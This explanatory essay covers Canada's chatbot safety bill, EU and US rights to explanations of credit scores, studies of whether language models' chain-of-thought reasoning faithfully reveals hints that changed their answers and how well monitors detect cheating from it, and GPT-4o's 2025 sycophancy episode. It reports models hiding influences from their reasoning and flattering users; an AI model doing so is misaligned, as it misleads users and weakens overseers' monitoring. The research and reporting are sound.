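In June 2026, the Canadian government introduced a bill that would regulate large chatbot services for the first time. The *Safe Social Media Act* (Parliament of Canada, 2026) would require a new Digital Safety Commission to issue guidelines on when companies should notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, the national police force. The guidelines would cover content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. This is broader than OpenAI's threshold because the violence need not be imminent. The Commission would have to consider privacy and freedom of expression, so its final guidelines could be narrower.

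The guidelines would not require companies to notify the police. Companies would have to publish their criteria for doing so, "if any", which implies that a company could have none. Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists no duty to notify the police among the obligations of chatbot companies. Companies also would not have to search conversations for harmful content. This could discourage careful monitoring, because a company may face lawsuits over what it finds and would have nothing to report if it never looked.

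A chatbot service would still have to interrupt a conversation at once if the user expressed an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, or if the conversation involved self-harm or suicidal thoughts. It would then have to direct the user to a crisis service with a person available. This referral offers help without telling the police, but the user could ignore it.

British Columbia's attorney general welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). Other critics think it goes too far. An *Epoch Times* article on the bill's AI provisions criticizes it for making chatbot companies intermediaries between users and the police, and for imposing unclear duties backed by fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue. The government's legal analysis, Department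 of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), lists freedom of expression and protection against unreasonable searches among the rights the bill affects.

The bill was still in committee on 5 December, with one day of public testimony left and amendments due in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The government has a majority, so it can decide which changes to accept.

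If the bill passes, companies will have to disclose how many times they notified the police, but that number would not show whether they reported the right people. To judge a reporting threshold, the Commission would also need to know how many referrals the police found justified, and how many people committed violence after a company banned them without reporting them. The bill does not require companies to collect either figure, though later regulations could add to what they must disclose.

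## The right to an explanation of a credit score in European law

OpenAI describes no way for users to contest a report to the police. In the European Union, by contrast, data protection law entitles many people refused credit by an automated system to an explanation that they can use to challenge the result.

The leading case began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a €10-a-month phone contract to a customer known in the court papers as CK. It did so because an automated assessment by a credit agency, now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, had rated her as not creditworthy. The agency told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that showed very good credit standing, which made the refusal harder to understand.

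*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment by the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), describes what happened next. Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain its logic, and the agency appealed, citing trade secrets. CK won that appeal in October 2019. But the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had already explained enough, although the agency had told CK nothing more since she won. She took the city to court, and the Vienna judges asked the CJEU what an explanation must contain. The CJEU answered in February 2025.

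### When a score counts as a decision

The case depended on two articles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. A company may make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Where the company relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

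Article 15 lets people ask any organisation what personal data it holds about them. If the organisation makes automated decisions covered by Article 22, it must also give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain the likely consequences.

Credit agencies could answer such requests by saying that they made no decisions. SCHUFA, Germany's dominant agency, estimates how likely someone is to repay and sends the estimate to a bank, which decides whether to lend. In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, a woman known as OQ had asked SCHUFA about her score after a lender refused her a loan. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but kept the factors and their weights secret.

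The CJEU held that a credit agency's calculation of a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The German court that referred the case had found that a bank almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not have to explain the score to the applicant, and the bank generally couldn't, because it doesn't know how the agency arrived at it.

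The ruling does not cover every score. If a lender looks at a score briefly but decides mainly on income and savings, the agency has probably not made a decision under Article 22.

### What the agency must explain

In CK's case, the CJEU held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process works and of its result. The agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the person must be able to understand which of their data the agency used and how. The court reasoned that the purpose of the right is to let people contest a decision effectively, which they cannot do without understanding the reasons for it.

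The agency therefore cannot simply send a complex formula or a detailed account of every step, because most people could not use either. It also cannot claim that its method is too complicated to explain.

A vague description is easy to read but leaves out what the person needs. The Austrian court had found in 2019 that "equal weighting" did not tell CK how the agency had reached her score. Two weeks after the CJEU's judgment, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), warned credit agencies that a general description would probably not be enough. The answer must address the individual's own case, and an agency that fails to provide one can be fined.

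The CJEU suggested an explanation between these extremes, in which an agency could tell the person how much a change in their data would have affected the result. This is called a counterfactual explanation. The court left the Vienna judges to decide whether it would be enough for CK.

The words "actually applied" also require the explanation to be faithful: it must name the factors that produced the result. If Dun & Bradstreet sent the phone operator a worse profile than the one it showed CK, it has to explain the difference. CK may still be unable to check the explanation. An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted her to receive the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. With those she could have tested the explanation herself. The CJEU did not require the agency to give her all this, so she may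 have to rely on a regulator or a judge to test it.

### How to weigh trade secrets

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if disclosure would reveal a business secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket rule. An agency that claims secrecy must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the agency's interests against the applicant's in that case. It may decide that the applicant should receive all, some or none of the disputed details, but secrecy cannot justify refusing all information.

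This stops the company that benefits from secrecy from deciding what stays secret. It also requires regulators and judges to make technical judgments. The Vienna court needed an outside expert just to work out what information CK should receive.

### One refusal explained in three ways

An invented score shows how much depends on the type of explanation. Suppose a lender requires 60 points and calculates them as

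score = 80 − 15*L* − 0.4*U* + 3*Y*,

where *L* is the number of late payments in the past two years, *U* is the percentage of the credit limit in use, and *Y* is the number of years at the current address, up to ten. Mira has one late payment on file. She owes €2,000 on a card with a €4,000 limit, so she is using 50% of it, and she moved house a year ago. Her score is 80 − 15 − 20 + 3 = 48, and the lender refuses her.

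| What the lender tells her | Correct her data | Change her conduct | Contest the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The formula and the pass mark | Only if she also sees the data behind her score | Yes, if she can do the algebra | Yes, since every factor is visible |
| "Late payment −15, credit in use −20, time at address +3" | Yes, she can spot a late payment that isn't hers | In part, since she learns what counts but not how much has to change | Yes, she can ask why moving house should matter |
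| "You would have passed if you had used 20% of your limit" | No, the other data stay hidden | Yes, she has an exact target | Hardly, since she sees only one factor |

Suppose the late payment belongs to another customer with the same name. Removing it would raise Mira's score to 63, and she would pass. If she receives only the statement about her credit limit, she may repay €1,200 to bring her use down to 20%, when a free correction would have been enough. Article 15 also entitles her to see her data, so she could still find the mistake if she knew to look for it.

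The lender's statement is true, but Mira would also have passed without the late payment, or with five years at her address instead of one. A counterfactual explanation is supposed to give the smallest change that would reverse the result, but one late payment, 30 percentage points and four years have no common unit. Whoever writes the explanation has to decide which change counts as smallest, and can choose one that draws attention away from a doubtful factor.

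Ranking the factors involves a similar choice. The next table compares Mira's points with the best possible result on each factor and with an invented average for applicants who only just pass.

| Factor | Mira's points | Compared with the best possible | Compared with applicants who just pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | −15 | 15 worse | 12 worse (average −3) |
| Credit in use | −20 | 20 worse | 6 better (average −26) |
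| Time at address | +3 | 27 worse | 6 worse (average +9) |

When Mira is compared with the best possible result, time at her address hurt her most and the late payment hurt her least. When she is compared with people who barely passed, the late payment hurt her most and her use of credit helped. Both rankings are correct, but the second is more useful to her because it explains why she failed and they passed. An explanation that ranks factors should therefore state which comparison it uses.

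The most useful explanation for Mira would fit on half a page. It would list her data, the points for each factor and at least one change within her power that would have led to a different decision.

### National courts after the ruling

German courts have disagreed about who is entitled to an explanation and what it should contain. Two regional courts in Bavaria reached opposite results in April 2025. LG München II's *Endurteil v. 04.04.2025* (2025) found no automated decision under Article 22, so the company owed no explanation, and held that the company could keep its algorithm secret in any case. LG Bayreuth's *Endurteil v. 29.04.2025* (2025) required an explanation of which data had affected the score, how, and with what weight, and held that trade secrecy did not justify withholding it.

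OQ's case returned to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which ruled in her favour in November 2025, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*. She had applied for a €5,000 loan in July 2018 and had no record of missed payments. SCHUFA gave her a score of 85.96%, which the bank classed as "significantly increased to high risk". Read as a chance of repayment, the score means that about one in seven similar borrowers would default, though a borrower might take 86% for a good mark.

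The Wiesbaden court required SCHUFA to say which data it had used and why they help predict repayment, and to rank them by their influence on the score. SCHUFA must also explain how changes in the data would alter the score, and why 85.96% counted as high risk. It may keep its formula and comparison groups secret. This comes close to what would help Mira, because it combines weights with counterfactuals. The court ordered the regional data protection authority to enforce these duties but did not prescribe how, and it allowed an appeal.

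More recent rulings have focused on whether a decision actually depended on the score. In June 2026 Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), overturned a judgment in favour of a man whose score a mail-order company had looked up in 2019. A bad score could have led the company to refuse him payment by invoice or in instalments, but the court held that he is entitled to an explanation only if a score contributed decisively to an actual decision that significantly affected him. The lower court had not established that there was such a decision.

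Germany's Federal Court of Justice took up the same question on 21 October 2026. ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reports that the court set aside the judgments in four cases about SCHUFA scores and sent the cases back to Dresden for a new hearing. According to Nicolas's *SCHUFA-Urteil* (2026), the key question is whether a company's decision about a contract depended decisively on the score. Hesse's *SCHUFA vor Gericht* (2026) adds that SCHUFA does not have to provide more information for now, but that the court strengthened consumers' position on proof.

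The weak point of the European right is that it is hard for applicants to prove how much a score mattered. Only the company that refused them knows, and it may have reason to play this down. The bank in OQ's case argued that the score was one consideration among many. The Wiesbaden judges were not persuaded, partly because the bank used a scoring model built specially for that type of loan, a fact few applicants could discover for themselves. Requiring a real decision is a fair reading of Article 22, but it can protect consumers only if courts make lenders disclose how they used the score.

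### The proposed change to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. For contracts, Article 22 currently allows an automated decision only if it is "necessary", and it is unclear whether automation can be necessary when a person could make the decision instead. The proposal would allow automation even in that case. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objects that this would move Article 22 away from being a prohibition with limited exceptions.

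EU governments seem less keen on the change. A draft compromise they discussed in early 2026 appears to drop it, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). By June, the package's separate proposal on AI had a provisional deal, and the two proposals had "diverged sharply", according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026).

Even the Commission's version would mainly affect when a lender may automate a decision. An applicant could still ask for the logic behind the decision, because Article 15 also covers automated decisions that an exception permits. The AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation for some high-risk uses.

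### The American duty to give reasons

For decades, American law has required lenders to explain refusals, whether or not a machine made the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must give the specific principal reasons or tell applicants that they can ask for them. Citing internal policy or saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

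This avoids the dispute about proof in Germany and Austria, since the duty falls on the lender and applies to every refusal. But the reasons can be very short. The official commentary on Regulation B says that giving more than four is unlikely to help, and a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it may write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant had not lived at their address long enough.

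The commentary also accepts choosing the reasons by comparing the applicant either with people who scored at or just above the pass mark or with all applicants. By the first method, Mira's notice would list late payments and length of residence, but not her use of credit. She would learn the most useful thing, which is to check the late payment, but not what score she needed or how to reach it.

In 2022 and 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for these rules, issued two circulars stating that lenders using complex algorithms must give accurate and specific reasons, even if their models make those reasons hard to identify. In May 2025 the Bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents as it cut back on guidance generally. Lenders must still give reasons because the Act and the regulation require it.

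### Objections to explaining scores

Lenders worry that applicants who know the rules will improve their scores without becoming safer borrowers. For example, if Mira's bank raised her card limit from €4,000 to €10,000, her €2,000 debt would fall from 50% of the limit to 20%, and she would pass while owing as much as before. If she repaid €1,200 instead, she would get the same score and owe less.

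The risk therefore depends on the factor. A record of paying on time is hard to fake, and an applicant who pays punctually to improve it is doing what the lender wants. If applicants can improve their score just by raising a credit limit, the lender can replace that factor, for example with the total amount owed. Lenders have a stronger case for secrecy in detecting fraud, because explaining which signs revealed a fraud could help someone avoid detection next time.

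Explanations could also expose trade secrets, because competitors could combine many of them to rebuild a formula. Mira's lender uses a starting 80 points and three weights, so anyone with the data and scores of four suitably different applicants could work out all four numbers by solving four equations. But a real model may have hundreds of factors that affect one another, and the ranking required in Wiesbaden reveals much less than exact points. An agency that fears copying can also ask a court to limit what it discloses, though it is harder to justify hiding from an applicant that her address counted against her.

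Some models may be too complex for any short list of reasons to be accurate. A factor's effect can depend on all the others, so a late payment can matter greatly for one applicant and hardly at all for another. Asking a language model to write the explanation would not solve this, because its account could be fluent and still not match how the score was calculated.

Counterfactuals are more reliable here because the agency can change one entry, run the model again and report the new result without simplifying anything. But the result holds only for that version of the model, and only if everything else stays the same. If the agency updates its model while Mira is paying off her card, she may reach her target and fail again.

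Agencies can also choose a simpler model. Blasek (2025) notes that SCHUFA used more than 250 criteria across six scores for different industries. According to PPC Land, the company announced a score in April 2025 with twelve published criteria, whose points people can add up themselves. A simpler score may predict less well, which could lead to more bad loans or more needless refusals. SCHUFA chose to publish its criteria and points, which suggests that it considers the risks of gaming and copying manageable.

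The most serious doubt is whether explanations change what happens to people. CK had a final judgment in her favour and still had to go back to court for an explanation of why she was refused a €10 phone contract. OQ waited more than seven years for the ruling on her 2018 loan application, too late for the money to be useful. An explanation also does not oblige anyone to lend. If Mira's late payment were real and she could not afford to repay her card, she would understand the refusal better but still would not get the loan.

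These delays are a reason to enforce the right faster rather than abandon it. An explanation can help at once when the data are wrong, as in Mira's case, and people who want to contest a decision need to know what it was based on. The right may do more good through its effect on agencies, which have a reason to drop factors they cannot defend if they must justify each one. SCHUFA's new score is consistent with this, but Blasek notes that the company dates its move towards transparency to 2022, before either CJEU ruling. The new score did weaken SCHUFA's defence in OQ's case. The Wiesbaden judges saw no good reason to withhold explanations of the old score from her when the company had promised to publish how the new one worked.

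## Explanations that language models give for their own answers

A credit agency can produce a counterfactual explanation by rerunning its model. With a language model, people usually just ask why it gave an answer, and they get a clear, confident reply. A nurse might ask a chatbot which of two doses to give a patient and mention that a senior colleague prefers the higher one. The chatbot recommends the higher dose, citing the patient's weight and kidney function. If it chose that dose because of the colleague's opinion, the explanation omits what the nurse most needs to know, since she wanted an independent check.

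### Reasoning before an answer and justification after it

A language model produces text piece by piece, calculating each piece from all the text so far. Many current models write out a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps can shape the answer because the model calculates the answer partly from them. When a model adds up a bill, for example, it can write down a subtotal and use it in the next step. A model can also write a justification after it has answered, but that text can no longer affect the answer.

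Both kinds of explanation are generated text, not records of the computation. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) point out that a model's calculations run in parallel across the whole network, so any description of them in sentences must leave things out. Like the notes someone makes while solving a problem, written reasoning is part of the work but may not include everything that influenced the result.

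Even specialists sometimes treat a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, as a way to interpret the model. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that about a quarter of recent research papers that use chain of thought treat it this way. Among the medical papers, 16 of 42 did.

Most users never see the full reasoning. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what appear to be summaries of it, whereas the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 shows the full text. A summary is also generated text, so it adds another chance of leaving something out. Summaries can also be missing altogether. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing on long simulated cyber tasks when the UK AI Security Institute tested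 the model, which was released in September 2026.

People are also poor judges of which text tells them how a model works. Palod and colleagues showed participants answers from DeepSeek-R1 with explanations and asked whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. Participants said yes for 56.5% of R1's full reasoning texts and 83% of the justifications, which a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written afterwards.

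### The hint test

Researchers cannot check a model's written reasoning directly against its computation, because they cannot fully interpret that computation as a process of reasoning (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*). They can, however, introduce something likely to affect the model's answer and see whether the written reasoning mentions it.

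1. The researchers ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option C.
3. They keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. They count how often the written reasoning in those cases acknowledges the hint.

The result is

faithfulness rate = switches with reasoning that acknowledges the hint ÷ all switches to the hinted answer.

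The faithfulness rate counts only the answers that a hint changed. If a hint changes 20 of 100 answers and the reasoning acknowledges it in 5 of those 20, the rate is 5 ÷ 20 = 25%. A user also needs to know how often hints change answers. In this example, the reasoning doesn't acknowledge the hint in 15 of the changed answers. A model that changed only 2 of 100 answers and never mentioned the hint would have just 2 such cases, even though its faithfulness rate would be zero.

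Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, traces the method of giving a model hints and checking whether its reasoning mentions them to Turpin, Michael and colleagues' *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They found that a model could, for example, be swayed by a supposed expert's suggested answer without mentioning it in its reasoning. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested six kinds of hint on two newer models. Young reports that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When further training made models exploit hints more often, their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

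Young then tested 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases and acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of them, or 69.7%. The acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models and also varied greatly with the kind of hint. Larger models did not reliably acknowledge hints more often.

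| What the hint told the model | Share of switches in which the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

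The professor's opinion is closest to the nurse's case, and the models left it out nearly half the time.

The percentages depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, almost twice its score in Anthropic's, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit. A second way of judging the same 10,276 cases raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. The safer conclusion is that every model sometimes omits a hint that changed its answer.

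Users who read only the final answer learn even less. In a rough keyword count, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's downloadable model, the count found signs in 93% of the reasoning texts and none of the final answers.

The problem persists in more recent models. Dhoot and Hao (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, gave 11 models simple hints to wrong answers. GPT-5.5 chose the hinted answer without mentioning the hint 38 percentage points more often than it chose the same answer when given no hint. For two other models the difference was only 3 points. Each model answered only 60 questions, and if Dhoot and Hao saw only summaries of GPT-5.5's reasoning, the summaries may have omitted some mentions of the hint. Hints influenced Gemini 3 Flash the most, but it was only average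 in how often it failed to mention them.

### What an omitted hint proves

Zaman and Srivastava think the hint test wrongly counts incomplete explanations as false. If the nurse's chatbot takes account of both kidney function and her colleague's opinion but mentions only kidney function, its explanation is true but incomplete. To test this, they had three small models answer the same questions many times. With one model and a hint from a professor, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned the hint was close to 90%. When the hint was in the metadata or was a visual mark, extra attempts made little difference.

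Some apparent unfaithfulness is therefore incompleteness, but a user like the nurse, who reads one explanation instead of sixteen, would still be misled. Zaman and Srivastava also found that a hint can affect the answer through the reasoning without appearing in it. The colleague's opinion might lead the chatbot to dwell on facts that favour the higher dose, and those facts might then lead it to recommend that dose. Each step of the reasoning would have contributed to the answer, but the nurse would still not learn why the chatbot had picked those facts.

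Another weakness of the test is that models sometimes change their answers at random. If a question has four options, a model that randomly switches from its first answer will choose the hinted one about a third of the time. The hint didn't cause the switch, so the model would be correct to leave it out of its reasoning, but the test would count the omission against it.

Unfaithful reasoning also appears without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in answers to ordinary questions. A model might say that one river is longer than another, then say the opposite when the question names them in reverse order, and give a plausible argument each time. Models that reason at length did better on these tests but were not entirely faithful.

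### Tasks that need written reasoning

An incomplete explanation is sometimes enough for an overseer. For example, someone checking whether a model cheated on a task needs only enough evidence to detect the cheating. If the model cannot do the task without writing out its steps, those steps should contain at least some of that evidence.

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) tested this argument with mathematics problems that a model had failed ten times out of ten. The researchers supplied a clue to the answer, so a correct solution almost certainly meant the model had used the clue. Some clues stated the answer, while others required work, such as a calculation embedded in the notes to a software change. Among 21,272 runs with clues that the models could not use without written reasoning, METR found only three in which the reasoning plausibly neither showed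 the main steps nor mentioned the clue.

This standard is looser than the hint test's. A model could pass by working through the numbers in the clue while claiming to have seen them in a dream. The claim would mislead a user who took it literally, but an overseer could still see how the model got its answer.

METR also had a second model read the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue, and judge whether the first model had used a clue. The second model caught 99.3% of the cases and wrongly flagged 3.8% of genuine solutions. If models cheated in 10 of 10,000 runs, such a detector would catch about 10 and wrongly flag about 380 others, so a person would still have to review the flags, as with ChatGPT accounts. The setting was also artificial, because METR used a special prompt to make the models rely on the clues.

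Other studies also found that models show more of their reasoning on hard tasks. When Dhoot and Hao used hints that took some working out, the models followed them only slightly more often than chance would explain, and showed the working when they did. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind scored the reasoning behind correct answers to difficult questions, checking whether a person could follow it and whether it contained every step needed to reach the answer. All five models scored at least 95% on both measures. However, a Gemini model did the scoring, and a complete argument for an answer may not be the reasoning that produced it.

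In OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, a monitoring model did substantially better when it could read Astra's reasoning than when it saw only actions and final answers. But Astra's reasoning was less informative than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because it was shorter and often left out evidence the monitor needed. In one test on health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, while its reasoning gave a rationale that appeared independent of that opinion. However, Astra's final answers acknowledged the opinion's influence more often than Sol's did.

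The range of tasks that need written reasoning is also shrinking. The UK AI Security Institute found that, without writing any steps, Sol had a 50% success rate on mathematics problems that would take a person 3.6 minutes, and Astra had the same rate on problems that would take 30.9 minutes. The institute warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that developers need auditing methods that go beyond reading a model's reasoning.

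### Whether explanations help people judge an answer

An ordinary user has no monitoring model and must use one explanation to decide whether to believe the answer. To see how well people do this, Palod and colleagues recruited five groups of 25 high-school graduates and gave each person eight problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The AI's answers were right for four problems and wrong for the other four. Participants earned a bonus for each answer they correctly judged to be right or wrong, and few could solve the problems themselves.

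| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Justification of the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and justifications persuade people whether or not the answer is right, but their figures support this only weakly. The justification raised acceptance of wrong answers by about four percentage points, but the full reasoning left it unchanged and the summary lowered it slightly. Arguments on both sides lowered it most, by about seven points. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so even a seven-point difference is about one standard error and could easily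 be chance.

Participants judged answers less accurately when they found the full reasoning helpful (56% correct) than when they found it unhelpful (67%). They accepted 87% of the answers in the first case and 36% in the second. Convincing reasoning apparently made them less suspicious without making them better at spotting errors.

Palod and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2025) that found a clearer effect. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers to general-knowledge questions, including the wrong ones. People relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources or when the explanations contained inconsistencies.

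Explanations can also make people overestimate how well they understand a model. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) asked 28 people to predict how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. When they saw the model's explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

Explanations help a great deal on some tasks. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. People who saw only the AI's answer got 48.5% of the questions right, while those who also saw its explanation got 72.5%. When the AI was wrong, the share who found the right answer rose from 27.5% to 47.5%. Explanations written by experts helped less, raising overall accuracy to 55.5%.

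The difference is probably because some explanations are easier to check than others. LSAT questions test reading and logic, so a person can compare each step of an explanation with the passage. Palod's participants could not check a physics derivation in the same way. An explanation that is easy to check can be useful even if it is not faithful. If a model says that 91 is not a prime number because it equals 7 × 13, anyone can confirm this by multiplying, regardless of how the model found the factors.

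A checkable argument can show that an answer is right, but not what influenced it. An employer cannot learn from a good argument for rejecting an applicant whether the model marked her down for her accent. Finding that out takes a faithful explanation or some other kind of test. Explanations are also far from complete protection against errors, since people who had them in the LSAT study still failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

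### What a product could offer instead

Showing sources is an obvious improvement for factual answers. The nurse's chatbot could display the relevant line of a dosing guideline beside its recommendation, so she could compare the two in seconds. A bare list of links would help less. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users took the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy, as they did with fluent writing.

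When an AI agent reports on its work, users can check the report against a log of its actions. Ordinary software can record which commands ran and what they returned, so the log does not depend on the model's account. In its developer documentation, Anthropic suggests telling Claude to check each claim in a progress report against a tool result and to state what it has not verified. The report is still generated text and may be wrong, and the log can be too long to read. A product could make checking easier by linking each claim to the log entry that supports it, such as linking "all tests passed" to the test results.

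For calculations, a model can write a short program for a computer to run. Young describes a version by Lyu and colleagues in which the model translates a question into code and running the code produces the answer. If the guideline dose is 5 mg per kilogram and the patient weighs 62 kg, the nurse can see that the program multiplies the two and gets 310 mg. She knows exactly how the program reached the answer, but not why the model chose that rule. The method also does not work for open-ended questions that nobody can translate into code.

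Telling people how confident a model is seems to do little to improve their decisions. In the LSAT study, people who saw the AI's estimated probabilities got 47% of the questions right, no better than those who saw only its answer. Palod and colleagues cite earlier work in which models were often overconfident when asked how sure they were. They also cite a study in which confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the system's real accuracy but did not improve their decisions. With a specific warning, such as "I could not find this patient's latest kidney test", the nurse would at least know what to check.

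She could also test the colleague's influence by asking again in a new conversation without mentioning the colleague. One changed answer might be chance, but a product could run the question several times each way and report how often the recommendation changed. This would take more computing, and someone would have to guess which detail to test. But like the hint test, it would measure the colleague's influence without relying on the chatbot's explanation.

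## How user ratings helped make GPT-4o flatter its users

Someone who cannot judge a chatbot's explanation can still say whether they liked the answer. ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons send these ratings to OpenAI, which can change the system. The buttons are the simplest kind of feedback channel, a way for people to report on a system to someone who can act. In April 2025, the ratings probably helped make ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them when it should have given honest advice. The change came with an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model.

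### The update and its withdrawal

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that the new version flattered users and also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

OpenAI watched early usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

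Users also complained in public. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user objected that ChatGPT was calling people brilliant, visionary and even divine, and that nobody was accountable. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, heard from several journalists who wanted to cover the story.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI thanked everyone who had spoken up. OpenAI also lists user feedback among the signals it was monitoring that weekend. Complaints and internal measures therefore both exposed the fault, though outsiders cannot tell which mattered more. Willison called the first account "relatively thin" but compared the second, which OpenAI published on 2 May, to a good report on a service outage. The second explains much more about the cause, but OpenAI describes that diagnosis as an early assessment.

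### How ratings became a training signal

Late in training, OpenAI gives a model prompts, scores its answers, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The score combines reward signals that measure, for example, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

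The weight of each signal matters as much as the choice of signals. OpenAI's accounts do not give the weights, but an invented example shows their effect. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. A frank answer scores 0.9 on quality and 0.6 on ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.7 on quality and 0.9 on ratings. If ratings have weight *w*, then

total score = (1 − *w*) × quality + *w* × ratings.

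| Weight of ratings | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| 35% | 0.795 | 0.77 |
| 40% | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.80 |

Above 40%, training favours flattery, even though neither answer has changed and quality still counts for half or more of the score.

The example also shows how changes that are harmless individually can cause harm together. Suppose ratings start with a weight of 20%, and two changes each add 15 percentage points. Engineers who tested either change alone would see the frank answer win, with ratings weighted at 35%. With both changes, the weight would be 50% and the flattering answer would win.

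OpenAI thinks something similar happened to GPT-4o. The update combined the new ratings signal with other changes, including to how the model used memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company says user feedback probably amplified the shift, because it can favour agreeable answers. It has not published a comparison of the same update with and without the ratings, which would show how much they contributed.

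Dropping ratings would also lose information, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A developer could instead keep them and measure quality better. If the quality signal penalised flattery and gave the flattering answer 0.5 instead of 0.7, the frank answer would score higher overall, at 0.75 to 0.70, even with ratings weighted at 50%.

### Why the tests did not stop the release

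Before the release, OpenAI tested the model on sets of prepared questions, which it calls offline evaluations, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests that informed the release decision specifically tracked sycophancy, although the company's published rules discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. OpenAI was also researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made that work part of its release checks. The safety tests that could block a release mainly covered direct harm by malicious users.

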